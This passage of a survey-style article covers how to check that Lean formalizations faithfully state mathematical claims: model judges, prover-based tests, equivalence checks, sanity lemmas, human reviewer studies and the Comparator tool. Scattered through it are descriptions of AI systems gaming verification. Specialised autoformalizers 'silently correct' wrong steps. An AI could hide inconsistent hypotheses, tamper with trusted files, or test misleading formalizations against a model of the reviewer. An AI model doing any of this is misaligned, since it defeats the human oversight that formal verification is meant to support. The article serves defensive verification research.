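*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) divides the task differently, using judges that check whether every symbol stands for something in the source or the library, whether each formal statement matches its source sentence, whether every claim in the source appears in the Lean code, and whether the conclusion follows. Checking in both directions is useful because a translation can omit a hypothesis even when everything in it is accurate.

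They also prove that adding a judge can increase the number of unfaithful translations accepted when the system keeps trying until something passes. If the judge wrongly rejects a faithful translation, a later, unfaithful one may pass instead. Suppose the existing checks accept a faithful translation for a share c of problems and an unfaithful one for a share w, and the new judge would reject a fraction f of those faithful translations and accept a fraction m of the unfaithful ones. If the sequence of attempts stays the same, the new share of unfaithful acceptances lies between mw and w + cf. For example, if c is 60%, w is 20%, f is 10% and m is 40%, it lies between 8% and 26%. Such a judge might eliminate more than half of the unfaithful acceptances or increase them by almost a third, depending on what the autoformalizer writes after a rejection.

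### How accurate are newer judges?

Patel and colleagues compared several judges on their 200 human-labelled translations of graduate-level statements and definitions, a test set called MA-Align. They chose the items to make the numbers of faithful and unfaithful translations more equal, so guessing would score roughly 50%. The last column gives the same judges' accuracy on CriticLeanBench, an older set of easier problems:

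| Judge | MA-Align definitions | MA-Align statements | CriticLeanBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 80% | 79.0% |
| CriticLean 32B | 80% | 75% | 86.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76% | 61% | 85.4% |
| CriticLean 14B | 68% | 56% | 84.4% |

Three of the four judges did worse on the harder mathematics, and the smallest was barely better than guessing on theorem statements. Accuracy on competition problems is evidently a poor guide to accuracy on advanced material. GPT-5.2 also had an advantage because its prompt contained examples from the same collection of textbooks. The set is small, and if it is split evenly between statements and definitions, the margin of error on each MA-Align figure for GPT-5.2 is around seven or eight points.

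Judges do better on easier material. Gui and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to decide whether Lean statements matched their English versions on miniF2F and another set of competition-style problems. A manual check of 100 verdicts, half of them acceptances, agreed with 94. A second judge, GPT-5.4 mini, agreed with Gemini on 88.5% of a separate sample, though two models can agree because they make the same mistake.

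None of these judges is among the strongest models now available, which may well be more accurate. But retries are a problem even with a stronger judge. A judge that wrongly accepts 20% of unfaithful statements will accept at least one of five independent unfaithful attempts 67% of the time. If the error rate is 2%, this will still happen 10% of the time.

### When back-translation still helps

Back-translation is useful for catching large mistakes with little effort, such as a missing hypothesis or the wrong kind of object. It also suits tasks that can tolerate some errors, like filtering training data. For a single important theorem, it works best as a guide for a human reader. DeepSeek flagged the missing word "closed", which was the exact problem in Herald's statement, and a person could have confirmed it in seconds. Rejections are worth checking this way because many of them are wrong.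 A system that simply discards each rejected statement and tries again loses the reason for the rejection and gives the judge another chance to err.

Several precautions follow from the failures above. The user should choose the statement before the judge sees it, so that an acceptance isn't the best result of 128 attempts. The back-translator should not see the original claim, and should receive the full definitions with comments removed and suggestive names replaced by neutral ones. It should also state the type of every variable and what the Lean operations do in unusual cases, such as division by zero. A good back-translator with those instructions might report that `r ^ (1/3 : ℝ)` is half the cube root of |r| when r is negative. That would give a reader a reason to try r = −8, which a translation into ordinary English would not.

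## What can attempted proofs reveal about a statement?

One can test a formal statement by giving it to a prover and seeing what the prover can prove, instead of asking a model to read the statement. A misleading name or comment can fool a back-translator but can't make Lean accept a proof. However, a prover works only with formal statements, so the user has to know what result to expect if the statement is faithful. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala et al., 2025) distinguishes sameness of meaning from a validation criterion, a computable test that only approximates it. All the tests below are such approximations, and each misses different errors.

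### Trying to disprove the statement

The simplest test is to try to prove the statement's negation. A typical theorem says that certain hypotheses imply a conclusion for all values of the variables, so proving its negation means showing that for some values the hypotheses hold and the conclusion fails. For version B of the extreme value theorem, which lacks the word "nonempty", the empty set is an immediate counterexample.

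A disproof shows that the formal statement is false. If the informal claim is known to be true, the statement must be a misformalization, and the counterexample often shows where the mistake is. If the claim is an open problem, the disproof could be a discovery, so someone has to check whether the counterexample also applies to the informal claim. Looking for a disproof can't detect a misformalization that happens to be true, such as version C.

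*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to test autoformalizers, and includes claims that should be false. Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 reasoning steps from solutions that human experts had marked correct, and had a language model alter each step slightly to make it wrong. An autoformalizer translated both versions, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 tried to prove and disprove each translation. A translation can't be faithful if it turns a correct step into a false statement, or a wrong step into a true one. Cornish and colleagues call the second error silent correction.

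One step assumes that 3ˣ = 5 and derives the value 45. The Kimina autoformalizer translated this step with x as a real number. When the researchers changed 45 to 51, Kimina made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formal version of the wrong step was vacuously true and therefore provable.

All four specialised autoformalizers in the study often made silent corrections. One of them, Goedel, was the best at translating correct steps but also had the highest rate of silent correction on the three harder datasets. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, made silent corrections much less often. Cornish and colleagues suspect that the specialised models learned to do this from being trained to produce correct Lean proofs.

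The benchmark counts an error only when the prover finds a proof or a disproof, or when the translation fails to compile. A weak prover therefore makes an autoformalizer look better than it is. Even a perfect score would not establish faithfulness because, as the paper points out, a translator that turned every correct step into 0 = 0 and every wrong step into 0 = 1 would pass.

### Looking for contradictory or unnecessary hypotheses

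To test whether a statement is vacuous, one can keep its hypotheses, replace its conclusion with `False`, and run a prover on the result. If the prover finds a proof, nothing can satisfy the hypotheses.

*DeepSeek-Prover* (2024) describes an early example. A Lean statement assumed that a certain determinant equals D for all nonzero a, b and c, and concluded that D² = 154. The prover found that this assumption is contradictory, since the determinant is −a + 25b − 11c, which is 13 when all three numbers are 1 and 12 when a is 2 and the others are 1. The paper's proposed correction asserts that the square of the determinant is 154 for all nonzero a, b and c. This version is no longer vacuous, so it would pass a vacuity test, but an attempt to disprove it would show that it is false, because 13² is 169.

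Contradictions can be hard to see by reading. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe one in an earlier version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. In a problem about the minimal period of an infinite repeating word, the Lean hypotheses implied that 0 is not a period. But 0 always counts as a period in Lean, because moving a word by 0 places never changes it. A model used this contradiction to "prove" the problem. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals whose back-translation passed as faithful. A review of the proof then showed a contradiction between two hypotheses, one on the order of the list of zeros and the other on its completeness.

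*Beyond LLM Judge* now checks finished proofs by replacing the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and running the same proof again. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses are contradictory. This check takes little effort, but it detects a contradiction only if the proof used it. Searching for a proof of `False` from the hypotheses doesn't require an existing proof, but no algorithm can find every contradiction, as *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) notes. Proving that at least one example satisfies all the hypotheses is more conclusive, because it rules out vacuity.

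A contradiction can also come from the source. *An Impossible Asylum* (2021) describes a published logic puzzle whose hypotheses are themselves contradictory. The prover Vampire derived the contradiction in a few dozen milliseconds.

Version C passes the vacuity test, because plenty of functions and sets satisfy its hypotheses. What gives it away is that its proof uses none of them. Che, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProofPatch*, describe a tool that drops each hypothesis in turn. It then reruns the original proof, tries nine automatic provers, and tests random values to look for a counterexample. One of their examples is a function that moves a whole number x into the interval from `lo` to `hi`:

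```lean
def clamp (lo hi x : ℤ) : ℤ := max lo (min hi x)
```

The first theorem about the function says that if `lo ≤ hi`, the result is at most `hi`. This hypothesis is necessary, because without it the tool finds a counterexample with `lo` = 1, `hi` = 0 and x = 1, where the result is 1. The second theorem has the same hypothesis and concludes that the result is at least `lo`. Its proof still works without the hypothesis, so the hypothesis is unnecessary. In version C, all three hypotheses are unnecessary, which is suspicious in a formal statement of a famous theorem.

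Che and colleagues ran these tests on 1,527 Lean statements labelled as faithful or unfaithful, most of them AI translations of ProofNet exercises, and compared them with a model judge. Some of the counts below are worked out from percentages:

| Reason for flagging a statement | Flagged | Correctly flagged | Share of unfaithful statements found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample or contradictory hypotheses | 47 | 45 (96%) | 5% |
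| Either of these, or an unnecessary hypothesis | 85 | 75 (88%) | 8% |
| Model judge says unfaithful | 906 | 792 (87%) | 87% |

The two flags counted as wrong in the first row may be correct, because both statements are false when n = 0, even though humans labeled them faithful. Unnecessary hypotheses are weaker evidence of misformalization, because faithful statements sometimes have them.

The prover-based tests missed over 90% of the unfaithful statements. According to Che and colleagues, the ones they missed are true and consistent but about the wrong thing. That claim may be slightly too strong, since the automatic provers and random tests are fairly weak and probably missed some false statements too. The tests can still add something to a model judge on harder material. On the graduate-level statements, the judge flagged 78, 40 of them correctly, while the tests flagged 8, 7 of them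 correctly.

### Proving that two formalizations are equivalent

A prover can also compare two formal statements of the same claim, usually an AI translation and a version that people have checked. It assumes the first statement and tries to prove the second, then does the reverse.

Without restrictions, this test accepts far too many pairs of statements, because it counts any two theorems, such as versions A and C, as equivalent. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational". Mathlib contains proofs of both, so a prover can prove either one without using the other. The test accepts more such pairs when the prover is stronger.

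Researchers have therefore restricted the prover. Qi Liu and colleagues introduced the best-known version, BEq, in 2025. As *ITPEval* (2026) describes it, BEq first tries `exact?`, a command that searches the library and the assumptions for a quick proof, and then lets a language model combine a limited set of tactics. In BEq+, Poiroux and colleagues replaced the model with a fixed sequence of tactics, which makes the results reproducible. Their paper, *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024), reports that BEq+ recognised 48.3% of the faithful translations in a human-labelled set of 3,752, compared with 30.9% for `exact?` alone. A rejection by BEq+ is therefore weak evidence that a translation is unfaithful, since it rejects about half of the faithful ones.

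Restricted tactics can still prove easy theorems outright. *AIProver* (2026) therefore first checks whether either statement is provable on its own, and rejects the match if so. This prevents false matches, but the test can then never confirm a translation of an easy theorem. *AIProver* also reports the two directions separately, which shows a reviewer whether a translation is weaker or stronger than the reference.

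Li and colleagues restrict the steps a proof may use, rather than how the search for it is run. A proof may rearrange the logic of a statement, change its variables, weaken it in simple ways, or replace an expression with one that Mathlib proves equal or equivalent, such as `¬ Even p` for `Odd p`. A program rejects any finished proof that takes other kinds of step or makes no real use of the assumed statement. On 50 pairs of statements built to differ in meaning but be easy to prove separately, BEq+ accepted 44, while Li and colleagues' own search procedure accepted none.

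They also had GPT-5.6 Sol write the proofs. Under two of the four prompts, it proved both directions for 43 and 45 of 104 non-equivalent pairs. The inspection program rejected all 104, and accepted 330 of 407 equivalent pairs (81%) under the best prompt. The 104 rejections are less impressive than they look, because the program could hardly have accepted pairs chosen the way these were. The original data had labelled them equivalent, and the researchers reviewed at least 88 of them because their own tools had not certified both directions, though a person made each final decision.

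Even a perfect equivalence test would show only that two formalizations agree. If the reference contains a mistake, a translation with the same mistake passes. Without a reference, one could compare two independent translations, but they may share an error. Two people translating miniF2F's cube-root problem would probably both write `r ^ (1/3 : ℝ)`, which is the wrong function for negative numbers.

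Agreement between translators is weaker evidence that a translation is correct when they often make the same mistakes. Suppose two translators each get 10% of claims wrong, with half of each one's mistakes identical to the other's and the rest on different claims. They then agree on 90% of all claims, and about 5.6% of the translations they agree on are wrong, so keeping only those translations reduces the error rate by less than half. Two runs of the same model probably share more of their errors than two people would.

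### Checking expected consequences

Mohammad and Sheikh propose a test that doesn't need a second formalization of the whole claim. A language model writes probes from the English, which are statements that should follow from the claim, should imply it, or should not follow from it. A model translates the probes into Lean. A prover then has 30 seconds per probe to check how it relates to the formal statement, and an unexpected result counts against the statement.

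The test needs to check both what the formal statement implies and what implies it. Checking only that it has the claim's consequences would miss a statement that is too strong, and checking only that it follows from whatever implies the claim would miss one that is too weak. In one case, the claim was that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there, and the translation had dropped "closed". A probe about the function 1/x, which is continuous but not uniformly continuous between 0 and 1, exposed the error.

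Mohammad and Sheikh built DriftBench, which they describe as 2,183 pairs of English and Lean statements, to test the method. They made the unfaithful pairs by applying fixed rules, such as swapping quantifiers or dropping a hypothesis. With the false-alarm rate set at about 3%, the method detected 89.6% of these pairs, compared with 63.3% for a model judge, 58.9% for back-translation and 41.2% for checking whether the statement was provable. (The abstract attributes the 41.2% to typechecking, but the results table lists 11.4% for typechecking.) The method detected 94% of quantifier errors but only 66% of errors in the types of objects. The benchmark somewhat favours the method, because the method's probes are designed to detect the same kinds of alteration.

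A more basic problem arises when the informal claim is a theorem. Everything that should follow from it is then also true, so a prover can prove each of these probes without using the formal statement. Every probe also implies version C, because C is a theorem. With a perfect prover, versions A and C would therefore get identical results, and the test could flag only false statements. Mohammad and Sheikh's definition of faithfulness has the same gap. It requires the formal statement to be provably equivalent to versions that competent mathematicians would accept, and C meets this requirement.

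The test can distinguish two true statements only when the prover is too weak to prove a probe without using the statement. In their sample of 384 AI translations, Mohammad and Sheikh attribute 63% of the false alarms to proofs the prover couldn't complete, and they suggest using stronger provers. That would reduce false alarms, but it would also let more misformalizations pass. Checking whether each proof uses the formal statement, as Li and colleagues do, might solve this problem.

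The paper also describes an error that its probes missed. The original claim was that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective, but the translation replaced groups with monoids, which need not have inverses. Mohammad and Sheikh class this as a difference in convention that no probe can reveal, and they flag it with a separate check that compares the types in the formal statement with those expected from the English. But the monoid version is false. The map that sends a pair of natural numbers (a, b) to a + b has a trivial kernel, because only (0, 0) goes to 0, yet it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. A direct attempt to disprove the statement could have revealed the error.

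### Testing a definition with sanity lemmas

A sanity lemma is a small, easily understood consequence of a definition. Its proof is meant to show that the definition behaves as intended. A prover can avoid using a true theorem, but a definition is neither true nor false, so the prover has to use the definition to prove anything about it.

The faulty definition of a polynomial with odd coefficients, from the *Formal Conjectures* repository, shows how the choice of lemmas matters:

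```lean
def HasOddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

As noted earlier, no polynomial satisfies this. Suppose that someone tests it with these lemmas:

1. 2X + 1 does not have odd coefficients.
2. If f has odd coefficients, so does −f.
3. If f has odd coefficients, then f(0) is odd.
4. X + 1 has odd coefficients.

The first three are provable because nothing satisfies the definition, which makes the second and third vacuous. The fourth is false because the coefficient of X² in X + 1 is zero. Testing a single example that should satisfy the definition reveals the problem, which a hundred more lemmas like the first three would not have done.

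The example has to be well chosen, though. The repository's faulty definition of polynomial growth went wrong at n = 0, but it still works for finite groups because the exponent can be 0 and Lean sets 0⁰ to 1. A test with a finite group would therefore have missed the error, which a test with the integers would have caught.

Passing all four lemmas doesn't prove that a definition is right either. Suppose that a different formalizer requires only the constant coefficient and the leading coefficient to be odd:

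| Lemma | Faulty definition | Constant and leading coefficients odd | Corrected definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2X + 1 does not qualify | true | true | true |
| If f qualifies, so does −f | true | true | true |
| If f qualifies, f(0) is odd | true | true | true |
| X + 1 qualifies | **false** | true | true |
| X² + 1 does not qualify | true | **false** | true |

The second definition passes the first four lemmas but wrongly accepts X² + 1, whose middle coefficient is zero. Lemmas are most useful when they include examples that should qualify, examples that should narrowly fail, and extreme cases such as zero. An AI system that misunderstands a concept may write a wrong definition and then choose lemmas that fit the same misunderstanding. This is less likely if a person writes the lemmas before seeing the definition.

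### How *Formal Conjectures* tests its statements

*Formal Conjectures* encourages contributors to add lemmas of this kind for every new definition. The repository has 2,144 test statements, which are sanity checks, and 608 API statements, which develop the basic theory of definitions meant for reuse. Together, these two groups make up 36.4% of the repository's statements. About 98% of the statements in these groups have proofs in the repository, compared with 5% of its solved research problems.

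The supporting statements, which also include some textbook results, are spread unevenly. The files based on the OEIS, an encyclopedia of integer sequences, have 1,455 of them for 345 research problems, probably because the first few terms of a sequence are easy to check. The Erdős files have 654 for 2,770 research problems. Problems that use only Mathlib's definitions need fewer such tests, but lemmas about definitions don't catch a missing hypothesis in the main theorem.

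To catch errors like that, the project relies partly on AlphaProof, which regularly tries to prove and disprove statements across the repository and also checks new submissions. When people inspect the results, they mostly find misformalizations. This is expected with open problems, because a quick proof is usually more likely to come from a mistake in the statement than from a breakthrough. But real solutions do occur, and 17 of the 100 open problems in the project's first fixed test set have since been reclassified as solved, 13 of them with a formal proof. The project therefore has someone inspect every result on an open problem.

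AlphaProof's failures are much less informative. It had attempted all 100 audited statements, including the four unprovable ones, in ten runs at each of two search budgets, and it disproved none. It proved between 43% and 49% of the set in the same runs, so it was a capable prover, but it did not expose the four bad statements. Before treating a failed disproof as reassuring, a user could plant errors in similar statements and measure how many the prover finds.

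## What must a human reviewer read, and how reliable is the review?

Automated checks leave the final judgement about a formal statement to a person. The argument for relying on that person is that a statement is usually much shorter than its proof. Miranda gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof runs to hundreds of pages and can be audited by few people. The theorem itself fits on one line: if n is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Once someone has proved it in Lean, Lean's kernel checks the proof, and a reader has to check only that the Lean statement expresses the theorem.

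The argument gets stronger as AI systems produce more. Miranda's colleagues worried that models write faster than anyone can read, so people skim the output and trust it without understanding it. With Lean, an AI system could make a proof a thousand times longer without adding anything to what the reader must check. Miranda presents this as a form of scalable oversight, the supervision of AI work that is too long or difficult for people to check directly. He accepts that the reader must still understand "the statement, the definitions, and the assumptions".

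The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only the definitions of whole numbers, addition and powers. A theorem about a new kind of object can be just as short but require pages of definitions, so the argument's strength depends on how many definitions the theorem needs.

### How many definitions can change a theorem's meaning?

Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, counted them for 38 theorems. Their algorithm, Lean Compass, takes a theorem and lists the declarations (definitions, theorems and axioms) in the same project that can affect its meaning. A toy example shows the rule it uses:

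```lean
def limit : ℕ := 10
def IsShort (l : List ℕ) : Prop := l.length ≤ limit
theorem aux : 3 ≤ limit := by decide
theorem short_example : IsShort [4, 5, 6] := aux
```

The statement of `short_example` mentions `IsShort`, so Compass keeps that definition. The first part of the definition shows only that `IsShort` is a property of lists. The part after `:=` gives its meaning and mentions `limit`, so Compass keeps `limit` too. It drops `aux`, which appears only in the proof. Changing `limit` to 1,000 would change the claim in `short_example`. No change to `aux` can do that; at worst, the kernel would reject the proof. In general, Compass follows every reference except those inside a theorem's proof, and it always keeps axioms.

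Yanahama and Sannai tried this on six Lean projects. For each theorem, they compared the number of declarations that Compass kept with the number that the theorem depends on in any way, including through its proof:

| Project | Theorems | Average reduction | Declarations left per theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime number theorem | 8 | 99% | 1–2 |
| Carleson's theorem (Fourier series) | 9 | 96.2% | 5–105 |
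| Brownian motion | 5 | 94.4% | 2–14 |
| PhysLib (theoretical physics) | 5 | 69.0% | 11–94 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 6 | 59.8% | 1–16 |
| XMSS (digital signatures) | 5 | 27.3% | 8–22 |

The evidence here supports the optimistic argument. The classical form of Carleson's theorem depends on 1,963 declarations, but only five, including the theorem itself, can change its meaning. The median across all 38 theorems is nine such declarations.

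The percentages are a poor guide to how much reading remains, though. XMSS has the lowest reduction, but none of its theorems leaves more than 22 declarations to read. Two intermediate results in the Carleson project leave 105 each, despite reductions of about 90%, and a physics result called Wick's theorem leaves 94. Yanahama and Sannai did not measure how long the reading takes, and a single declaration can be one line or fifty.

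Compass also treats Mathlib as correct and leaves its definitions out of the list, but a reader can misunderstand those definitions even if they are correct. For miniF2F's cube-root problem, Compass would list only the theorem itself and leave out Mathlib's definition of real powers, which causes the unexpected behaviour. The semantic errors in the *Formal Conjectures* repository came from misunderstandings of this kind, and a shorter reading list won't help a reviewer who shares them.

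A theorem's assumptions may not appear next to it, because Lean lets an author declare variables and hypotheses earlier in a file and then includes them in later theorems. Rute (2025) warns that an AI system could make a proof look believable by putting inconsistent variables before the theorem, though he adds that such tricks have been rare so far. Running `#check` on the theorem prints its full type, including any hypotheses added this way.

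### How well do people read formal specifications?

The argument also assumes that people read short formal statements accurately, and the evidence for this is mixed. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) looked at 25 papers that claimed temporal logic was interpretable or transparent. None had tested the claim on anyone except the paper's own authors.

They then ran a test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Participants saw a map for a game of capture the flag and a specification of how the blue team could move. The specifications were written in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for conditions that must hold always, or eventually, within certain time limits. Participants had to decide whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that met it would win the game, whether some plan could meet it and still lose, or whether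 no plan could meet it.

Here is a made-up example of the last kind. "Be at the flag at some point, and be at home at some point" sounds like an instruction to fetch the flag. But a team that starts at home and stops at the flag also satisfies this wording.

On average, participants got 13.6 of 30 questions right, or 45%. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. The score is slightly harsh because choosing the wrong kind of invalidity counted as an error. Still, most answers about valid specifications were right, while most about specifications that allowed a loss were wrong, which is the more dangerous mistake. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped after finding one winning plan, although the question was about all plans.

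People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Some questions showed the formula, some an English version and some a decision tree. Participants preferred the English version, but the format made no detectable difference to their accuracy. This suggests that translating a specification into English may not be enough to make it easy to check.

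Studies of people with training found similar results. Siu and colleagues describe one in which students on a specification course read a formal language, Z. The students recognised symbols correctly 89% of the time, but interpreted logical implications correctly only 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63% of the time. In another study, computer scientists trained in Z sometimes relied on habits of everyday language instead of logic, and years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

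Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's performance with active learning, a standard teaching method. The title of their paper, *STL: Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)*, suggests that the task remained difficult.

These experiments used temporal logic, not Lean, and most participants in the 2023 study were members of the public. But a reviewer of a safety specification does have to ask whether every behaviour that meets it is acceptable, which is harder than comparing a formula with a sentence.

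People do better at that easier comparison. The system in *LeanSide* (2026) translates students' proofs into Lean, checks them, and shows the students an informal version of each formalized step. Students who could not write Lean proofs on their own judged whether each step reflected their reasoning. They agreed with experts on 87% of the faithful steps and 83% of the unfaithful ones. These are good results for beginners, but the students still accepted about one unfaithful step in six, even though they were checking single steps of arguments they had written themselves.

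### How often do expert reviewers disagree?

Zhang and colleagues had three reviewers judge the same Lean translations of textbook statements without seeing each other's verdicts. On a random sample of outputs from Aristotle, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76–91% of cases.

On 69 outputs that compiled but that GPT-5.2 had rejected, pairs of reviewers agreed only 70–75% of the time. Most of these outputs were unfaithful, so reviewers could often agree by chance. Two reviewers who each rejected four fifths of the outputs at random would agree on 68% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.12 and 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The three reviewers gave scores of 10, 5 and 2 to one of the outputs, the false statement about a set of matrices described earlier.

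A majority vote can also miss errors. Two of the outputs that most reviewers accepted were wrong, as checks in Lean confirmed. One had dropped the hypothesis a ≤ b, without which the statement was false, and the other required an isomorphism that no group can have. An AI review by Claude Opus 5.5 with access to Lean, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol, had flagged both. When two of the human reviewers agreed, the AI review matched them 84–91% of the time, compared with 77–84% for the third human. On hard cases like these, a reviewer should probably have an AI model and a prover available, even if a person makes the final decision.

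Small error rates also add up when a theorem depends on many definitions. Suppose each definition independently has a 2% chance of containing a mistake that review missed. A theorem that depends on nine definitions then has a 17% chance of including at least one mistake, and a theorem that depends on 105 has an 88% chance. Some of these mistakes would be harmless, but the short-statement argument is much stronger for the first theorem than for the second.

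### Writing the statement before the proof

Writing and checking a reference statement before anyone looks for a proof makes review easier. Reviewers can take their time, and nobody can adjust the statement to suit a proof. The Lean community notes that Mathlib already contains statements, checked by its maintainers, of several famous results, including Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann Hypothesis. Anyone who proves one of those doesn't need to defend a new formal statement.

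*Formal Conjectures* does the same for research problems. Experts must review every contribution, and core Mathlib maintainers and outside experts audited the setup and first problems before the repository opened. *Formal Conjectures* reports that when mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem in 2026, formal proofs of the statements already in the repository confirmed both results. OpenAI used the repository's Navier–Stokes statement in the same way.

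The human-written errors in miniF2F and the unfaithful statements in the *Formal Conjectures* audit show that a reference statement can still be wrong. The audit doesn't show how much expert review helped, because it doesn't count the errors that reviewers caught before accepting a statement.

Lean's *Comparator* tool checks that a submitted proof matches the reference statement. Comparing the text of the two theorems isn't enough, because identical text in different files can produce different results, as Wieser pointed out in a Lean chat (Böving, Rute and Wieser, 2025). According to its documentation, the tool therefore checks that every declaration used in the theorem's statement is the same in the trusted file, `Challenge`, as in the submitted one, `Solution`. The check fails if the proof's author has quietly redefined a term that the statement uses. The tool also rejects axioms that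 the user hasn't permitted, and it can run the proof through a second, separately written kernel.

These guarantees depend on how people use the tool. Someone who controls the files that `Challenge` imports can change what the theorem means. Compiling `Solution` before running Comparator is also unsafe, because a malicious `Solution` could alter `Challenge` as it compiles.

Comparator is weaker when the solver has to supply a definition as well as a proof. The solver can restate the question as the definition, as with the blank in the 1997 IMO problem, and Comparator would accept the result. Its documentation therefore requires an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever a solver fills in a definition. This would apply to an AI system that proposes its own definition of safety.

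In December 2025, Rute's *Does anyone use Comparator?* called the tool a beta version at best. It has since become more established. Lean's manual now calls Comparator with external checkers the "gold standard" and lists "unaligned AI" among the risks that warrant it. The benchmark `lean-eval`, in Lean's package registry, uses Comparator to judge submissions and keeps the files solvers write separate from the trusted files they should not edit.

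### Matching a paper with its Lean code

A reviewer may have to check a whole paper against a repository with hundreds of declarations, and first has to find the Lean version of each result. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) presents LeanTrail, a tool for this. For each definition, lemma or theorem in a paper, a search program picks 20 candidate declarations. A language model then judges whether any of them means the same thing, and a separate program checks whether the proof is complete. The model isn't given the result of the proof check and can't change it, so it can misjudge a statement's meaning but can't make an unfinished proof count as finished.

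LeanTrail then gives each item one of five labels. Some projects also have a blueprint, which is a written plan for the formalization, so the labels take that into account. Two annotators labelled 98 items from three projects by hand to test the tool:

| Label | What it means | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Formalized | Lean has an equivalent statement with a complete proof | 7 |
| Statement only | Lean has an equivalent statement, but the proof is incomplete | 5 |
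| Partial | The closest version differs from the paper in some important way | 23 |
| Blueprint only | The plan has an equivalent statement, but the Lean code doesn't | 13 |
| Missing | Neither has a match | 50 |

One of the partial items is the main theorem of a paper on sets without arithmetic progressions. In the paper, one constant must work for every set. The Lean version introduces the constant after the set, so the constant can differ from set to set. This is the same quantifier swap as in version C of the extreme value theorem.

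LeanTrail labelled 91.8% of the items correctly with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge and 92.5% with GPT-6 Sol. Half of the items were missing altogether, which the tool almost always recognised, but it mislabelled roughly one in six of the other 48. When Gemini labelled an item as formalized, it was wrong 17.9% of the time. GPT-6 Sol never applied that label wrongly, but it missed about half of the formalized items. These rates come from only seven formalized items, and the annotators reached their labels jointly, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed. Venturim and colleagues say that a person should confirm the label before relying on it.

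LeanTrail reduces the searching, but the reviewer must still judge whether the formal statement means what it appears to mean. Siu and colleagues suggest changing the reviewer's task, such as by asking people which of several specifications is valid, or by showing them a specification with examples of behaviour it allows. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a system in which people label example behaviours as acceptable or not, and answer questions in ordinary language when they can, without having to read or write formulas. Each label eliminates every candidate formula that is inconsistent with it.

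This could work well for errors like the one in the capture-the-flag example, because anyone who saw a plan that ended at the flag would reject it. But labels can't distinguish two formulas that agree on every behaviour shown, so the examples have to include cases where a wrong formula and the intended one disagree.

### Can people spot a deliberately misleading formalization?

The Manifund proposal to formalize AI safety research combines several of these precautions. Its author would start with existing work, such as that of the researchers John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy, and produce the following for each result:

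1. A short article in ordinary mathematical language, written by a person, that contains only the definitions and the theorem or conjecture.
2. Notes on any differences from the original source.
3. A Lean target file, also written by a person, with the same definitions and statements, sanity lemmas, and `sorry` in place of most proofs.
4. Solution files, with proofs mostly written by AI.
5. A configuration file that lets anyone run Comparator on the target and solution.

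A reader would compare the article with the target file, run Comparator, and otherwise ignore the solutions. The article is short, so this is easier than extracting the definitions from a long paper full of motivation and proofs. However, the author may leave some definitions blank if other theorems in the file determine their meaning. Comparator's documentation warns about this case, so a person would have to read the definitions the AI system fills in.

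The proposal also suggests a way to check mathematical results that an AI system claims to have found on its own. The system would describe its results informally, a person would formalize the description by hand, and AI systems would then prove the person's version. If the original Lean statement had been too weak, its proof would probably not carry over to the person's version. The author acknowledges that human-written statements are most useful when they are short compared to their proofs.

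The proposal asked for between $7,000 and $30,000 and had no bids in July 2026. It listed a test of how well people spot malicious formalizations only as a speculative extra, and no such test seems to have appeared since.

The existing studies can't fill this gap because they measure how people handle accidental errors or specifications that researchers wrote for an experiment. If reviewers miss one accidental error in six, an author who wants to mislead them could choose errors they are more likely to miss. An AI system, for example, could test errors on a model of the reviewer until it found one that gets through. Reviewers may also become less careful if nearly every statement they see is faithful. In the STL experiment, participants tended to approve specifications even though half of them were invalid.

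## If the main theorem is verified, is the written argument verified too?

A machine-checked theorem often comes with a paper that explains the proof in ordinary language. The kernel checks only the Lean code, not the paper. An AI system can write code whose argument differs from the paper's, although readers tend to assume the two match. The best-documented case of such a difference is a proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026.

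### What OpenAI announced

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether smooth three-dimensional motion under these equations always stays smooth. The official problem lists four alternatives, A to D, and proving any one of them solves the problem. Under A and B, the motion stays smooth when no outside force acts on the fluid. Under C and D, for some smooth starting motion and some smooth force, no smooth solution lasts forever. The fluid fills all of space in A and C, and its motion is periodic in space in B and D.

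OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. About 10,000 agents running an unreleased model found it in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, spent another 17 hours on the Lean version. In the construction, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that shrinks, stretches and speeds up without limit, while its total energy stays finite. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

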